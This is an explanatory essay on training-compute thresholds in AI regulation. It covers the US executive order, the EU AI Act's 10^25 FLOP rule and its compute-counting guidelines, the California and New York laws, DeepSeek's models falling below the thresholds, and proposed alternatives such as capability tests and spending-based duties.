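In 2023, governments began using training compute to decide which models to regulate. A *compute threshold* is the amount of training compute above which a model's developer has legal duties.

| Rule | Compute threshold | Other tests | Status in late 2026 |
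|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Separate reporting for very large computing clusters | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 FLOP | The Commission can add models below the threshold and exempt models above it | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Heavier duties for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | In force since January 2026 |
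| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million | Takes effect in January 2027 |

President Biden's order required companies to tell the government about their largest training projects and the results of safety tests. It set the threshold at 10^26 operations until the Commerce Department set its own criteria. The order also covered any computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second, which at full speed would reach 10^26 in under twelve days. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Grok 3, the first model with an Epoch AI estimate above 10^26 FLOP, came out the following month, so no model known to exceed the threshold was released while the order was in force.

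Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce *systemic risks* (large-scale harms to public health, safety or society), report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that they will. They can argue that their model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but the duties apply until the Commission agrees.

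The Commission could not fine anyone for breaking these rules during the first year they applied. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

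California counts the compute for the original training run together with later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other major changes. New York's legislators first passed a version of the RAISE Act that covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in compute. It also covered models distilled from these if the compute for distillation cost over $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the law close to California's.

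### What the EU counts as training compute

In July, the European Commission (2025) published guidelines on how to calculate the figure. They aren't legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Developers may use either of two methods. One is the chip-time method that OpenAI used for AlexNet in 2018, though anyone counting operations would probably arrive at it. The other is the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for each training token, for which the Commission cites Kaplan and colleagues in a footnote. This citation is the most direct documented link between the early measurements and regulation.

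The Commission seems to have copied one condition wrongly. The rule leaves out the work a Transformer does in relating each token to the others in the passage. In Kaplan and colleagues' approximation, one token's forward pass takes:

2 × parameters + 2 × layers × passage length × width

The number of parameters is about 12 × layers × width². Dividing the second term by the first gives the share that the rule leaves out:

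passage length / (12 × width)

The rule is therefore accurate if the model's width is much greater than a twelfth of the passage length. The Commission's footnote instead compares the passage length with the number of parameters, a condition every language model easily meets, since even a million-token passage would require only about 83,000 parameters. For a model 16,384 units wide trained on passages of 131,072 tokens, the computation the rule omits would add two-thirds to its estimate. Most training uses much shorter passages, so the omission rarely matters, but it could matter more as developers train models on very long chains of reasoning.

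For models that might exceed 10^25 FLOP, the Commission wants developers to count all compute that contributes to capabilities, with several exceptions:

| Counted | Not counted |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that directly updates the parameters | Safety tests and other evaluations |
| Generating private synthetic training data, including samples that the developer throws away | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
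| Training the models that a developer merges into a new one | Training the larger model behind a distilled one |
| | Training separate models that score answers during reinforcement learning |
| | Exploratory experiments and failed attempts |

Some of these exceptions are sensible. A small company that distils a model can't know how much compute went into the original. But the exceptions also leave out much of what makes recent models good. By Epoch AI's estimate, most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, and distillation can transfer much of a large model's ability to one far below the threshold. Compute used to answer customers' questions doesn't count either, because it isn't training.

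The compute a developer uses must be within 30% of its estimate. This is stricter than the factor of two or three that OpenAI claimed for its estimates in 2018, and outsiders could hardly meet it, since Epoch AI's range for Claude 3.7 Sonnet spans a factor of nine. Even so, a developer that honestly reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP could have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the threshold.

The guidelines also use compute to decide what counts as a general-purpose model. The Commission first proposed a threshold of 10^22 FLOP and settled on 10^23, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the draft and final texts by the law firm Orrick. The Commission justified this threshold with eight models of roughly one billion parameters, which took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train. At the compute-optimal ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a model of that size would need only about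 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. The threshold is reasonable because developers now train small models on far more text than that, but it would make little sense if they returned to the compute-optimal ratio.

### Why regulators chose compute

Some of the people who measured compute also made the case for regulating it. Lennart Heim, who worked with Sevilla on the 2022 recount of training compute, later co-wrote *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). The paper argues that compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms because large computing clusters are detectable, regulators can deny people access to chips, compute is measurable, and a few companies control the supply chain.

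*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) applied this reasoning to legal thresholds. A developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will take before it starts, when there is no model to test yet. Compute is also easy to calculate, and larger runs tend to produce more capable models within a given approach to training. The paper recommended using compute as a first filter to select models for closer examination, and warned against using it alone to decide what precautions a developer should take.

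Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research laboratory, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. Better data and algorithms let smaller models outperform larger, older ones, and techniques used after training can add a lot of capability with very little training compute. A fixed compute threshold will therefore go out of date, and she thought regulators had given too little justification for the thresholds they chose.

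These positions overlap more than the titles suggest. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is an imperfect stand-in for risk, and the Commission calls it an "imperfect proxy" in its guidelines, as the law firm DAC Beachcroft notes. The disagreement is over how often the compute threshold will misclassify models, and in which direction. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, its developer has to do some paperwork and perhaps seek an exemption, but a dangerous model that stays below it misses the closer examination.

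### DeepSeek below the threshold

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, activates 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of the American thresholds. Using all 671 billion parameters by mistake would give 6 × 10^25, well above the EU threshold. The Commission offers its shortcut only for dense models, which use every parameter for every token, so a developer with a mixture-of-experts model has to adapt it.

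Turning V3 into a reasoning model added little. DeepSeek generated about 5.3 million answers to train R1-Zero. Suppose that every answer had reached the maximum of 65,536 tokens, and allow eight operations per active parameter for generating each token and learning from it:

5.3 million × 65,536 × 8 × 37 billion ≈ 10^23 FLOP

This is about 3% of V3's training compute. The rule underestimates the compute needed for long answers, but even if the true figure were five times as large, the total would be below 4 × 10^24 FLOP. This small addition raised the model's score on the AIME mathematics exam from far below o1's single-attempt score to slightly above it.

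Hooker's objection therefore holds up well. A model could match one of the most advanced systems on a hard test and stay far below every compute threshold. The EU's Commission can correct for this by designating a model below 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. California and New York have no comparable way to designate a single model.

DeepSeek also exposes a gap in the EU's rule for companies that modify someone else's model. Such a company takes on a provider's duties only if its changes use more than a third of the original model's training compute. If another firm had given V3 R1-Zero's reasoning training, it would have used perhaps 3 to 16% of V3's training compute and stayed exempt, despite raising the exam score fivefold. The Commission reasonably chose the one-third threshold to spare ordinary fine-tuning, but the rule was already outdated when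 it appeared in July 2025, six months after R1.

Compute may still be useful as a filter despite this example. V3's training compute was above the 10^23 FLOP that marks a general-purpose model, so a regulator with a lower threshold would have identified it. DeepSeek could reach o1's level at low cost partly because OpenAI had already shown that training a model to reason for longer worked. A compute threshold is therefore better at catching the first developers to reach a capability than those who follow.

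### Forecasting how fast capabilities spread

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had predicted much of this in March 2024. Its report, *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, projected how training compute and costs would grow and how soon others would catch up with the frontier. The report cites Sevilla and colleagues' 2022 paper for the growth of compute, which is another documented use of the early measurements in policy advice. But its forecasts used more recent rates, with compute for the largest models doubling every seven months and costs doubling every ten.

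Several of its projections can now be tested. The calculations below start from GPT-4, released in March 2023, which took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train at an amortized cost of $40 million.

| CNAS projection | What it implies | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the largest models doubles every seven months | 16 times GPT-4 by July 2025 | Grok 4 used about 25 times as much |
| The cost of the largest models doubles roughly every ten months | $280 million by July 2025 | About $490 million for Grok 4 |
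| The cost of a given capability falls about 1,000-fold in five years | 11-fold by December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3's final run cost about 7 times less than GPT-4 |
| Developers without the best chips trail by two to three years | GPT-4's level in 2025 or 2026 | DeepSeek reached it after 21 months |

The projections were good, and their errors in compute and cost are smaller than the uncertainty about Grok 4. The comparison between V3 and GPT-4 is rougher. V3 scored slightly higher on MMLU (88.5% compared with 86.4%), but DeepSeek's $5.6 million cost figure assumes a rental price and leaves out earlier experiments. The 11-fold fall was also an average over all developers, and nobody knows whether V3 was the cheapest way to match GPT-4.

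DeepSeek's speed is a weak test of how much export controls slow developers, because the company trained V3 on Nvidia's H800, a chip made to comply with the first US restrictions. The H800 had slower connections than the H100 but nearly the same computing speed. CNAS expected the cost penalty for developers with only older chips to grow to roughly tenfold by 2027. This forecast may never get a fair test, because it assumed that the controls would stay the same and work perfectly.

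CNAS also projected that the largest models would use 1,000 times GPT-4's compute by the late 2020s or early 2030s. Grok 4 already used 25 times as much as GPT-4. If compute grew four to five times a year from there, it would increase by the remaining factor of 40 by early 2028, though no public estimate for any model has yet exceeded Grok 4's. CNAS's projection of a millionfold increase in effective compute also assumes a thousandfold gain from better algorithms, and it is almost impossible to score because people disagree about how fast algorithms improve.

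The advice based on these numbers was sensible. CNAS thought restrictions on compute would slow the spread of capabilities without stopping it, and would work better if governments also regulated the models. It also noted that capabilities would spread more slowly if developers stopped publishing their methods.

### Too many models above the threshold

While DeepSeek stayed below the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a growing number of other models crossed it. Epoch AI had counted over 30 publicly announced models above the threshold by June 2025. At Grok 4's price per operation, a training run of 10^25 FLOP would have cost about $10 million in 2025, which many companies can afford.

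*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecast, with 90% intervals, that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26. It also forecast that the number of models crossing each threshold would rise every year. The early count of 30 models above 10^25 FLOP is compatible with the forecast but hardly tests it, because the total would need to grow only about 1.9-fold a year to reach even the top of the range. If developers keep shifting compute from final training runs to experiments and inference, the number could be lower.

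The trend was clear enough for governments to complain. In July 2025, MLex, a news service on regulation, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, and that the European Commission would tell member states in September about its plans for an update. By April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months.

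The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, mainly to give companies more time to comply with the rules for *high-risk* systems, such as AI used in regulated products. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the duties for general-purpose models stayed in place. By late October 2026, there was no public sign that the Commission had changed the 10^25 figure.

Part of the difficulty is that the measurements point in opposite directions. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary, in light of developments such as "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency", so that they reflect the state of the art. Suppose the aim is to keep catching models as capable as those that 10^25 FLOP produced at the end of 2023. If algorithms improve 2.8-fold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, the threshold should be 22 times lower three years later:

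10^25 / 2.8^3 ≈ 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP

If the aim is to catch only models near the frontier, the threshold has to rise as training runs grow. The largest known run at the end of 2023, Gemini Ultra's, used five times as much compute as the threshold. For Grok 4's run to exceed the threshold by the same factor, the threshold would have to rise to 10^26.

These two updates differ by a factor of more than 200, and policymakers cannot choose between them by measuring better. If a model of a certain ability can help someone build a weapon, it remains dangerous after better models appear, which favours lowering the threshold. But a threshold near 5 × 10^23 would cover one of the Commission's eight examples, a language model with only a billion parameters, and most governments would find that absurd. The act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so raising the threshold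 fits its wording better. However, models like R1 would then fall even further below it.

### Possible repairs

The simplest fix is to update the definitions regularly. California requires its Department of Technology to review them every year from 2027 and recommend changes to legislators. Kumar and Manning suggest that the threshold could move automatically, for example by covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. They estimate that this would cover a fairly steady 14 to 16 new models a year. Hooker also favours thresholds that move with the field, combined with an index of several risk factors.

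A threshold that moves with the largest training run keeps the regulator's workload manageable, but one company's large run could release a competitor's unchanged model from its regulatory duties. The regulator would also have to collect confidential data from developers to get a reliable figure for the largest run.

Revenue tests, such as California's $500 million threshold, spare universities and small companies that train a large model. They don't help cover capable models below the compute threshold, because in California a model has to exceed 10^26 operations before revenue matters. They could also spare a laboratory that has raised billions from investors but has no product to sell yet.

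Testing capabilities directly is the most attractive repair in principle, since regulators care about capabilities. It would have caught R1. But a test result depends on how much compute the model may use per answer, as it did for o1. A legal test would therefore have to set an inference budget, which a customer could later exceed. Testing also happens only after the developer has trained the model.

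The institutions for testing are also immature. The Commission warned in its guidelines that external evaluators might at first use inconsistent methods. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the Commission still had not asked the standards bodies to write technical standards for general-purpose models.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose attaching duties to companies instead of models. The duties would apply once a company's total spending on AI research and development passed a threshold, perhaps $1 billion a year. Total spending fits how laboratories now work much better than the compute used in one training run, since it includes experiments, reinforcement learning and the larger models from which smaller ones are distilled. A company also couldn't escape its duties by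 splitting its work among several models that each stay below a compute threshold.

A spending threshold would still have missed DeepSeek if its budget was well under $1 billion, as its published training cost suggests but can't prove. A combination therefore seems most workable: company spending to identify the developers that need continuous oversight, a fairly low compute threshold that only requires notification, and capability tests to decide which models need further oversight. The EU already has legal powers for parts of this, and notification takes so little work that a low threshold wouldn't burden small developers much. Policymakers would have to give up on a single number that separates dangerous models from safe ones, but none of the original measurements was presented as providing one.
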